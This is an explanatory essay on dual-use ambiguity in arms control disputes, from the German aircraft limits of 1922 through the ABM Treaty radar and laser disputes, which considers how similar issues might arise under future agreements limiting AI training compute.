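# Dual-use ambiguity in arms control disputes and in future AI agreements

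## What dual-use ambiguity is and how it becomes a treaty dispute

Dual-use ambiguity arises when an object or activity could serve either a purpose that an arms control agreement permits or one that it forbids, and outside evidence does not show which. A large radar can watch for attacking missiles or track satellites. A laboratory that grows a dangerous germ may be preparing a vaccine or a weapon. Governments have argued over such cases for about a century. Researchers now ask whether the same arguments would arise under an agreement that allowed some uses of AI chips and banned others.

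### The aircraft rules of 1922

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having military aircraft but not civil ones, so someone had to define the difference. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, forcing Germany to accept, among other things, a definition that the Allies had not yet written. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German aircraft registration, dates the definition to 14 April 1922. Three weeks later the Allies lifted their ban on building aircraft in Germany.

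The result was a bright-line rule, which replaces a judgment about purpose with something measurable. *German Air Traffic*, a July 1922 report in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, relays the figures given by the French under-secretary for air, Laurent Eynac. An aeroplane counted as military if it could climb to 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres an hour or carry more than 600 kilograms. Fuel capacity was also limited. Airships could hold at most 30,000 cubic metres of gas if rigid, 25,000 if semi-rigid and 20,000 if non-rigid. Pilotless aircraft, and aircraft suited to military fittings, counted as military whatever their performance. An Allied Committee of Guarantee checked each design before construction could begin.

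The Allies did not hold their own aircraft to the same test. In answer to a parliamentary question, recorded in Hansard (1923), the British government said that a British aircraft entering Germany was civil if it was "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type". A German aircraft had to meet the limits on power, ceiling, speed, fuel and load. Limits such as speed can be measured, whereas judging what a designer intended requires some trust in the designer.

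Because the limits were based on measurable features, they also caught airliners. The Staaken E 4/20, an all-metal, four-engined aircraft with room for 12 to 18 passengers, was complete in September 1920. It could exceed 200 kilometres an hour, and the best fighters of that year were hardly faster. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922 under rules introduced after it was built.

In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of 24 weapon technologies and attempts to limit them, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) class military aeroplanes as easy to tell from civil ones from 1903 to 2020. German manufacturers in the 1920s protested that no sharp line between the two yet existed. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the overlap depended on the type of aircraft. A fighter with a machine gun firing through its propeller had no civil equivalent, but a fast transport did, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge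 that both sectors have used the same aircraft to carry people and goods.

The rules lasted four years. By 1925 new German airliners were outgrowing them, and Vocke describes how manufacturers got around them. Junkers submitted its three-engined G 24 to the Allied committee as a weaker "G 23", then flew the G 24 in Germany under Swiss and Swedish registration. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and a German airline flew them on the Baltic with Italian markings. The Allies reaffirmed the limits in June 1925, when, in Vocke's judgment, they already looked almost ridiculous. The Paris agreements of 2 May 1926 abolished the limits but kept the ban on warplanes.

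Vocke gives the general improvement in relations between France and Germany as one reason for the change. The restrictions had also harmed France by provoking German retaliation. In its report on the signing of the Franco-German air pact, Time noted that Germany had closed its frontier to French planes and confiscated those that came down on its soil, so traffic between northern and southern Europe had to detour through the Netherlands.

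### Four sources of ambiguity

Some disputes begin with an undefined term. Before 1922 the Allies had cleared certain German aircraft types as civil. Their inspectors thought the clearance covered only aircraft finished between the armistice of November 1918 and 10 January 1920, when the treaty came into force. Junkers took it to cover any aircraft of a cleared type, whenever it was built, and kept building them. In February 1922 the inspectors listed 190 aircraft that German firms had built, or were still building, in breach of the construction ban. More inspection could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the clearance meant. According to Vocke, they eventually agreed that a quarter of the disputed aircraft would go to the Allies and the rest would stay impounded until the ban ended.

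Even when a treaty's terms are clear, measurements can be too uncertain to show whether an activity exceeds the limit. Suppose a treaty caps some quantity at 150 units, and the available sensors are accurate to within a factor of two. A reading of 100 then fits any true value from 50 to 200, and a reading of 200 fits any from 100 to 400, so either reading is compatible with both compliance and a breach. The evidence is conclusive only for readings below 75 or above 300. Between those values, a suspicious government and a trusting one can disagree about whether the same reading indicates a breach. Seismic estimates of underground nuclear explosions have posed this problem in practice.

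Better instruments do not help when inspectors need to know what equipment is for. An essay in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can see what it could make, but not what its owner intends to make. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the work of the historian Richard Shuster, describe the same problem among Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919, who had about 7,000 factories to check. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery intended for making arms, but many machines could serve either purpose. One firm, Rheinmetall, was able to produce artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which Germany had to accept because it had been defeated. A treaty partner of equal strength could refuse them.

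A permitted activity can also bring a party close to a forbidden one. An observer may then know exactly what the party is doing and still worry about how quickly it could switch. Eynac thought Germany could soon have between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aeroplanes, all of them legal. A later example comes from the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, or defences against long-range ballistic missiles. According to *ABM Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Pentagon planned in 2001 to build missile silos in Alaska that it described as a test site, and it would not rule out turning them into a working defence.

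The difficulty of resolving an ambiguity depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military or forbidden use from the permitted one. A treaty needs closer inspection when the uses are hard to tell apart. Integration is how far the technology has spread through a state's civilian economy and its military. When it has spread widely, inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the treaty, and the inspected state has more to lose by letting them in. The uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is confined to few places, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements almost never emerged for technologies that are both widely spread and hard to distinguish by use, such as drones,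 cyber weapons and equipment in space. They call this combination the "dead zone".

Their ratings come from case studies, and they do not claim that technology alone decides outcomes. The essay in War on the Rocks makes the same reservation about germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, partly because fermenters have both civilian and military uses, and partly because of political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

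### From a sensor reading to withdrawal

A dispute over an ambiguous object develops in stages, usually in this order: a sensor reading, a private query, an explanation, a public charge, a countercharge, and then a settlement, suspension or withdrawal. Governments sometimes skip a stage or return to an earlier one. The ABM Treaty shows the procedures that Cold War negotiators created to handle such disputes.

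The reading usually comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and other remote sensors a state itself operates to monitor a treaty. According to NTI's summary, each party could use these means to check the other, and neither could interfere with them or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Both governments could therefore collect a steady supply of pictures and signals without foreign inspectors crossing a border, but most of this evidence concerned size, shape, position and emissions. The treaty required future early-warning radars to be at the edge of the national territory and face outward. Satellite images can show whether a radar meets both conditions, but not what it is for.

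The query goes to a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties raise compliance questions in private. The remit of the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission included "ambiguous situations". Because the discussions are private, one government can ask about a building without accusing the other of a violation, and the other can explain the building, or quietly alter it, without admitting to one.

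A state's explanation may be true and still fail to persuade, because proving it would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a shipyard, where a visit to confirm a limit on battleships could expose the secrets of every other vessel under construction. A state that refuses such a visit may be hiding a breach or protecting something the treaty does not cover.

If the private channel fails, the accuser may go public. That makes it harder for both sides to back down, since each has told its own citizens and allies that it is right. The accused state often responds by accusing the other of doubtful projects of its own, and the original question becomes one of several in dispute. The dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, followed this pattern in the 1980s.

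Parties often settle treaty disputes through an agreed statement, a later text in which they define a disputed term. Agreed statements supplied much of the ABM Treaty's detail. One required a party's two permitted defence sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and another required the parties to discuss limits on any future defence that relied on new physical principles. An agreed statement can clarify a vague term, but it helps less when a purpose is hidden, unless the parties use it to replace the judgment about purpose with a measurable limit.

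Suspension means that a party stops carrying out some or all of its obligations while the treaty continues to exist. Withdrawal ends the party's membership. Many arms control treaties allow withdrawal under a "supreme interests" clause. The ABM Treaty's clause let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary circumstances put its supreme interests at risk, and did not require proof that anyone had cheated. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty lapsed the following June. His stated reason was that the United States wanted to test and develop missile defences. The Pentagon's own compliance group had reported in July 2001 that the planned tests could violate the treaty.

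### Misreading, cover story and pretext

When one government accuses another of breaching a treaty over an ambiguous object, the accuser may have sincerely misread evidence of a permitted activity. The accusation may also be correct, with the innocent explanation serving as a cover story for a real breach, as the railway work at Rheinmetall did. Or the accusation may be a pretext, made because the accuser has already decided to leave the treaty or build something it forbids and needs a public reason.

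A pretext, unlike a breach or an ambiguity, depends on the accuser's motives, so it can coexist with either one. A government that has already decided to leave a treaty may cite a real breach or an old ambiguity that nobody had minded for years.

Outsiders can look at how each side treats new evidence. A sincere accuser should say in advance which inspection or data would satisfy it, and drop the charge once it gets them. If it answers each concession with a new demand, the charge looks more like a pretext. A state with a cover story has reason to refuse to provide the evidence that would settle the matter. These signs are not conclusive, because the innocent shipyard owner also refuses inspectors, and an accuser that has caught its rival lying before has fair grounds for asking for more.

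The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearer definitions and better sensors can prevent a misreading, and intrusive inspection can expose a cover story. Neither does much against a government that has made up its mind, although a precise rule may leave it with a less convincing excuse.

### Compute, FLOP, training and inference

Proposals to limit AI by treaty mostly count the work that computers do, and four terms recur in them.

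Compute is the processing done by AI chips. Developers rent it or build their own capacity in data centres, where thousands of chips work on one job. Vaynman and Volpe left computing hardware out of their main data set because it is not itself a weapon, but in a quick classification they rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, the combination that defines the dead zone. They caution that states had so far had little reason to limit this hardware, so the absence of treaties shows little about whether the technology prevented them.

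A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. The total for a job is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach, and the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A treaty could set its limit at such a number, as the Allies set theirs at 170 kilometres an hour.

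Training is the computation that creates or improves an AI model. Chips process a very large number of examples or practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves.

Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, which ordinarily leaves the model's weights unchanged. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so an agreement that limited training but permitted inference would need some way to establish which one a set of chips is doing.

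As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training, so no government can yet accuse another of violating one. Researchers have published drafts of such agreements.

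## Radars with two possible purposes, 1972–2000

### Why the ABM Treaty restricted large radars

A nationwide missile defence needs large radars as well as interceptors, and large radars take years to build. If either side began building them across its territory, the other would have years of notice, which officials called "lead time", before the defence could work. A staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, sent to President Reagan in July 1988, records that legal and policy experts across the American government agreed on this reason for the ABM Treaty's limits.

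The strictest limits applied to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically within milliseconds, instead of by turning the antenna as older radars do, and can follow many warheads at once. In Agreed Statement F of *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two delegations agreed not to deploy any phased array whose average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million, with certain exceptions. This limit was low enough that a Soviet warning radar of the 1980s, whose transmitter measured about 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres, would have reached it with an average power of 2,500 watts.

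Any large phased array therefore needed an exception, and the exceptions depended mostly on purpose. ABM radars could stand at the permitted defence sites and test ranges. Radars for tracking objects in space, and radars used as national technical means, could stand anywhere. For early-warning radars the exception came from Article VI, under which neither side would deploy new ones "in the future" except on the periphery of its national territory and facing outward. (The same article barred testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which caused separate disputes.)

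The location rule made warning radars less useful for defence. A radar that faces outward from the border detects approaching missiles early but loses them once they pass overhead. A radar deep inside the country can track warheads until they are close to their targets, and interceptors need that information.

These categories overlapped from the start. American negotiators said in 1970 that the Soviet warning radars known in the West as Hen House had "a significant ABM potential", because they could track warheads at great distances. Warning radars could also track satellites. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how Soviet engineers developed their first warning radars from space-surveillance radars, and how a 1972 plan also assigned the whole warning network to track objects in orbit. The treaty did not explain how to classify a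 radar used for both early warning and space surveillance.

### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia. That location was legal for a space-tracking radar but not for an early-warning radar. The radar might also have been for battle management (tracking warheads and directing interceptors at them), which would have been illegal and much more threatening. To establish a breach, the United States only had to rule out space tracking.

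The National Photographic Interpretation Center's secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) assesses the radar's purpose from satellite pictures. The receiver building matched those of three sister radars. It was 95 metres long and would probably be 86 metres high when complete. The radar's bearing of 40 degrees filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage. Its antenna face was inclined at 20 degrees, the same as on known warning radars, which could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. Soviet satellite-tracking radars instead combined faces at several angles to cover the whole sky. The table sets the Center's angles and assessments beside the wavelengths that Podvig gives.

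| Radar | Assessed purpose | Inclination of antenna face | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk and its sister radars | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, warning version | Early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, satellite version | Space tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° | 1.5–2 m |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Battle management | 25° | about 0.1 m |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | Interceptor guidance | 30° | about 0.01 m |

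A radar's wavelength helped show whether it was suited to battle management, though not whether it was meant for warning or space tracking. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of two metres (a frequency of 150 megahertz), an 80-metre receiver has a beam about 25 kilometres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. At the 0.1-metre wavelength of the Moscow battle-management radars, the same antenna would produce a beam little more than one kilometre across. Long wavelengths suit long-range detection, but a radar that uses them locates warheads less precisely, and nuclear explosions can easily blind it.

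The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, describes the exchange from a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify obligations in outer space. These purposes matched the two exceptions in Agreed Statement F that did not limit a radar's location. Ellis replied that a radar in that position and facing that direction could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and that it resembled others that the Soviets had themselves identified as warning radars.

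His reply made space tracking an implausible main purpose, but Americans kept arguing about whether the radar was meant for battle management. In 1988 twenty senators wrote to Reagan that it would have about ten times the power of each radar in Safeguard, an American missile defence system from around 1970. It stood near Soviet missile fields, and its inland site reduced warning time by at least six minutes. The senators concluded that its likely purpose was battle management. However, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that analysts disagreed about whether such radars were suitable for an ABM system, and that the radars were vulnerable to direct attack and to blackout from nuclear explosions.

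The six lost minutes were evidence of battle management only if Soviet planners would have paid any price for the earliest possible warning. According to a CIA report of June 1986, the radar closed a gap in warning coverage, and its builders had put it near existing transport to save money. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes this explanation as accurate. The CIA did not declassify the report until 2000.

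Soviet evidence supports the CIA's explanation. According to Podvig, the Soviet government had approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for its early-warning network. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress and other Americans to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. They found that the radar had ordinary windows on most floors, depended on outside power and had no protection against nuclear blast. A radar that had to direct interceptors during a nuclear war would have needed to be much tougher.

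Soviet officials also knew that their public explanation was false. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI, because its antenna faced inward to cover the north-eastern missile threat. He added that the Americans disputed the many explanations they had heard about the control of space.

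The Soviet government kept denying a breach for almost three more years while it tried to get something in return for the radar. It halted construction in October 1987. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty review of August 1988 reports that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He proposed baffles that would restrict its beam to space tracking, with American inspectors to confirm the change. When the Americans refused, he suggested that the two countries run the radar together. The baffles would have replaced a promise about purpose with a physical limit that inspectors could check. But the building would have remained,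 and the United States insisted on demolition to restore the lead time.

The American government was divided over how to respond. The 1988 staff paper discusses whether to declare a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. By declaring one, the United States would have claimed the right to suspend some or all of the treaty. Most officials thought the radar qualified, but some of them still opposed a declaration because no agency wanted to suspend any of the treaty and an announcement without consequences might look weak.

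In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts that the leadership needed this time, because Shevardnadze had signed a leadership paper about the radar in November 1987.

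### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet countercharge concerned two American early-warning stations, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. Both already had radars when the parties signed the treaty, and the treaty did not require the radars' removal. In July 1983, the same month American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force ordered a phased array for Thule. It began operating in 1987, with two faces that together covered 240 degrees. Construction of a three-faced radar covering 360 degrees began at Fylingdales in 1989.

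Both governments agreed that these were early-warning radars but disagreed about whether replacing an old radar with a phased array counted as deploying a new one. American officials called it modernisation, which the treaty did not expressly restrict for warning radars. They also relied on "modernization by replacement", which the two sides had reportedly accepted for ABM radars in a secret agreement. Soviet officials answered that a phased array was a different technology, which the treaty limited specifically, and that neither Greenland nor England lay on the periphery of American national territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos* describes a Soviet protest in July 1987 that Thule could become part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*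 (Fischer, 1993) records that the radar also became a major issue in Denmark, which controls Greenland's defence.

The United States had a reasonable case, because accurate early warning makes both sides safer and radars so far from the country could have contributed little to defending it. The new radars were harder to reconcile with the treaty's text. Agreed Statement F allowed phased arrays for early warning only as Article VI provided, and Article VI ruled out future deployment away from the periphery. An earlier American decision also counted against the Reagan administration. In April 1980, the Air Force had told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays at these sites, partly because of possible conflicts with the treaty.

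The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about whether the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales complied with it. Delegation head Gerard Smith, legal adviser John Rhinelander and executive secretary Raymond Garthoff all concluded that the radars probably violated it. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation and later the first American commissioner on the consultative commission, defended both. In 1987 Rhinelander rated Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70 on a scale from 0, for absolute compliance, to 100, for the clearest violation.

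Those scores lean towards a violation, but they also show a gap in the wording. The negotiators had not written down whether modernising a warning station could include installing a type of radar that the treaty otherwise restricted. The United States agreed in February 1990 to let Soviet experts visit both stations, but inspection could not answer that question because it could confirm only facts that neither side disputed.

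In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales. A January 1986 press account, *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes*, mentions the Fylingdales part of the offer and reports that the Americans promptly rejected it. In 1988 American negotiators still had instructions to reject any such trade, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. Accepting one would have suggested that all three radars were equally suspect, when the United States regarded only Krasnoyarsk as a violation.

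The timing of the Soviet countercharge does not show whether it was sincere. Soviet representatives raised Thule and Fylingdales soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk in the autumn of 1983, but the Air Force had also recently signed the Thule contract. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), an internal paper, repeated the charge to the Soviet leadership, which might suggest that the charge was sincere. But the paper also treated the American case against Krasnoyarsk as a mere accusation, eleven months after Katayev had conceded it, so even internal papers could follow the official line. Three of the treaty's American negotiators thought the objection had merit, whatever its motive.

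### Vardø

At the treaty review of August 1988, Soviet delegates also brought up a radar at Vardø, in far north-eastern Norway. According to the State Department's note, they said it had begun operating in 1987 and that its emissions resembled those of American ABM radars tested in the Pacific. White House staff had to find out what it was. Officials told the American delegation not to mention it in reports because the subject was sensitive.

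The dispute became public in 2000, over Globus II, a more powerful radar at the same site. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, American and Norwegian officials said the radar tracked debris in orbit so that satellites could avoid collisions. The Russian Defence Ministry said the Americans had built it because the earlier radar could not follow all of Russia's missile tests, and had then given it to Norway's military intelligence service. A Russian general called the station "the last link" in a chain of radars for a future American missile defence.

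The debris explanation did not fit the location well. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with the general that a debris radar would be more useful nearer the equator. Vardø is 60 kilometres from Russia and within reach of the Plesetsk launch site, where Russia test-fired ballistic missiles. Norway's defence minister, Eldbjørg Løwer, described the radars there as debris monitors but would not discuss any intelligence tasks, which were classified.

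Spying on missile tests would not necessarily have broken the treaty. Agreed Statement F made an exception for radars used as national technical means, and governments watch missile tests partly to check compliance with arms control agreements. But Postol pointed out that detailed recordings of warheads and decoys could also help the United States design a missile defence. He thought the radar violated the spirit of the treaty, and suggested demolishing it or switching it off during Russian tests. An American defence official said the radar was not part of any missile defence and would not become one.

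This evidence casts doubt on debris tracking as the radar's main purpose. It does not prove the Russian charge, since intelligence gathering explains the location equally well. Russia did not plan to ask for an inspection, and one might not have helped much, because inspectors could have seen what the radar was able to record but not who would use the recordings.

### The lasers at Sary Shagan

A laser building at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, raised a similar question about purpose. The site was an agreed Soviet test range, and the treaty allowed both sides to test fixed, land-based lasers for missile defence at such ranges, so the dispute was more about how close the Soviet Union was to having a weapon than about whether it had broken the treaty. Hoffman describes a 1985 booklet in which the Pentagon showed a beam rising from a domed building there and said the Soviet Union had two ground-based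 lasers able to attack satellites.

On 8 July 1989 Velikhov brought ten Americans to the building. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) reports that they found 19 ruby lasers with an average power of five watts each, and a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts. Only one or two kilowatts reached the mirrors that pointed the beam. The visitors had expected something like a two-megawatt American chemical laser, at least 1,000 times as powerful as the beam leaving the Soviet building.

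They used the complex's power supply to help judge whether a larger laser could be hidden nearby. The whole complex had five megawatts for its lasers, computers, lighting and cooling. The carbon dioxide laser turned about 5 per cent of the energy it consumed into light. At that efficiency, a two-megawatt beam would have needed 40 megawatts, eight times the available supply.

This check has a weakness, because a chemical laser can draw its energy from fuel and so need much less electricity. The mirrors provided better evidence. In a report printed with Velikhov (1989), *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, the physicist Frank von Hippel explained that the beam from any hidden laser would have had to reflect off one small, uncooled mirror. The mirror was exposed to dust, which a powerful beam would have heated until it burned through the mirror's coating.

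Von Hippel also concluded that the carbon dioxide laser could not harm a satellite. Even a perfect beam at its wavelength, leaving an opening 0.3 metres wide, would spread to roughly 18 metres across at an altitude of 500 kilometres. The laser's full 20 kilowatts would then deliver about 80 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight.

The Pentagon did not change its assessment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989), a spokesman said that the visitors' videotape confirmed what the department had been saying for four years. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that the visitors had seen only part of a much larger programme. He had a point about the limits of the visit, which lasted about three hours and included no American laser experts. CIA analysts later told the group that there might be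 another laser facility at Sary Shagan. But his objection does not support the Pentagon's claim about the building in its picture, because American intelligence experts confirmed that the group had entered that building.

Around the beginning of 1987, Soviet Central Committee staff wrote *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, which opposed an earlier proposal for a visit. They admitted that the equipment was obsolete, but described one low-power laser as a mock-up for aiming future weapons and wrote that a specialist would see it was not a measuring device. In 1989, staff at the site told the visitors that the building was for laser radar research. This account of the building's purpose was incomplete, although the alarm about an existing weapon was false.

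The Central Committee staff had also predicted that Americans would accuse the Soviet Union of displaying old equipment and hiding its real achievements, much as Gaffney later did. The staff asked why their country should have to prove that it lacked such lasers. Officials opposed a visit partly to conceal how little they had.

In his editor's comment on *Laser Brightness Verification* (Braid and colleagues, 1990), von Hippel wrote that satellites can pick out a suspicious site by its large supplies of electricity or fuel, its cooling equipment and its openings to the sky. Inspectors can then look inside for about $10,000 in air fares. He estimated that ground stations able to detect laser tests from nearby would cost millions of dollars, and special satellites billions.

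### The charge of a double standard

Soviet and later Russian officials accused the United States of judging its own radars more leniently than theirs. The charge is strongest for Thule and Fylingdales. The American government applied Article VI literally to Krasnoyarsk, but defended its own radars partly by arguing that modern early warning was harmless. A literal reading of the location rule counts against all three radars. If the rule had banned only radars that could help much in a nationwide missile defence, all three would probably have been allowed. The Allies had been similarly inconsistent about German aircraft in the 1920s.

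The United States openly described its radars as early-warning radars and argued about what the treaty meant, while the Soviet Union misstated the purpose of Krasnoyarsk, and its own officials knew that the Americans were right. This difference does not make Thule or Fylingdales legal, but the false explanation gave the United States good reason to distrust later Soviet ones.

The Russian general who complained about Vardø in 2000 made the same comparison with Krasnoyarsk. Ellis had tested the Soviet explanation for Krasnoyarsk in 1983 by asking whether a space-tracking radar made sense there, and Postol applied the same test to Vardø when he objected to the debris story. But the physical evidence at Krasnoyarsk pointed to a purpose that the treaty forbade at that site, while the evidence at Vardø fit a permitted purpose just as well as a forbidden one.

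These disputes also needed different remedies. Comparing the Krasnoyarsk radar with its sister stations was enough to expose the cover story, and a short visit showed that the alarm over the Sary Shagan building was false. The parties needed an agreed statement on what counted as modernisation to resolve the disputes over Thule and Fylingdales. Vardø was harder to settle, because Norway and the United States could not have proved that the radar had an innocent intelligence purpose without revealing secrets to the country they were watching.

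## Air-defence missiles and missile defences, 1973–2002

Article VI of the ABM Treaty, which governed the location of warning radars, also restricted air defences. The Soviet Union had thousands of missiles for shooting down bombers, and American negotiators feared that it could upgrade some of them to stop long-range ballistic missiles. But neither government would give up its air defences, and the United States wanted to keep the option of defending Europe against short-range missiles. The negotiators therefore had to distinguish permitted defences from forbidden ones that used similar radars and rockets.

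### Two bans without definitions

Aircraft fly below about 30 kilometres. A ballistic missile with a range of 500 kilometres climbs above 100 kilometres and reaches about two kilometres a second, while an intercontinental missile reaches about seven. Stopping faster targets requires better radars and quicker interceptors, but there is no natural dividing line between one kind of defence and the next. Improving an air-defence system so that it can stop short-range missiles also brings it closer to stopping long-range ones.

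In Article VI of the ABM Treaty, the parties agreed not to give non-ABM systems the capability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". Outsiders find capability hard to judge, because it depends on details such as how well a radar can pick out a small warhead. They can watch a test, and an army is unlikely to rely on a defence it has never tried against a realistic target. The ban on testing therefore gave each side something to look for, but the treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missiles" nor "in an ABM mode".

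In April 1972, shortly before the signing, the United States announced its own definition of testing "in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, updated in April 2000, describes the definition. An interceptor counted as tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target on a strategic missile's trajectory, flew as part of an ABM test, or climbed higher than any aircraft it might have to shoot down. A radar counted if it measured such a target during re-entry or took measurements as part of an ABM test. The United States exempted radars used only to keep a test range safe or record events there. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition as binding.

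### The air-defence radar at Sary Shagan

In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a radar of the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system was tracking strategic missiles as they came down at the Sary Shagan test range. The State Department's account, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), gives two possible explanations. Soviet engineers might have wanted precise records of their own missile flights, or they might have been collecting data to turn the SA-5, or a successor, into a missile defence. The department thought the SA-5 was still far from being able to defend against missiles. It would have needed many more tests of a different kind and visible changes to the rest of the system, which had not occurred.

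The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet representatives denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and added that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or recording tests. The Americans had themselves announced this exemption in a 1972 statement. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, later told the Senate committee that the statement "may have hurt us".

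The activity stopped shortly after the query, which ended the immediate problem but did not show what the radar had been for. A government might stop because its rival had noticed a forbidden use, or it might give up a convenient instrument with an innocent use to avoid a quarrel.

In 1978 the two sides signed an agreed statement that defined "tested in an ABM mode". The text remained secret, but American officials described parts of it. A radar met the definition if it guided an ABM interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile counted only if an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. The parties also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time at the same range, and not to use air-defence radars to take measurements of strategic missiles. The last rule closed the loophole in the American statement, and observers could check it without deciding why a radar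 was switched on.

American accusations continued after the 1978 definition. American officials worried about other uses of air-defence radars at Sary Shagan, and the two sides reached a further understanding in 1985. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ban, but conceded that it knew of no breach of the 1978 definition. It was applying the American definition of 1972, so the two governments were again judging the same activity by different rules.

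Graybeal had doubts about making such definitions too precise. He told the senators that both sides needed to agree on what a treaty limited, but that a numerical limit on testing could invite the other side to "design around" it. General wording left more room to challenge suspicious behaviour, but also more room for the accused side to deny a breach, as the Soviet reply on the SA-5 had shown.

### What the consultative commission settled

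The commission had completed 15 sessions by September 1979. The United States had raised eight compliance questions there, and the Soviet Union at least five. Several concerned the Interim Agreement, a companion to the ABM Treaty that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

Some of these cases involved the same kind of ambiguity as the SA-5 radar. In 1973 the United States found unfamiliar silos under construction at Soviet missile bases. New missile launchers would have broken the Interim Agreement, but Soviet representatives said the silos were hardened control posts. The United States gathered more intelligence, concluded that they were, and closed the matter in 1977. The Soviet Union objected to shelters of about 250 square metres that American crews placed over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather,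 but reduced their size by almost half and later offered to stop using them.

In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. Graybeal called this the only clear violation of the commission's procedures that he knew of.

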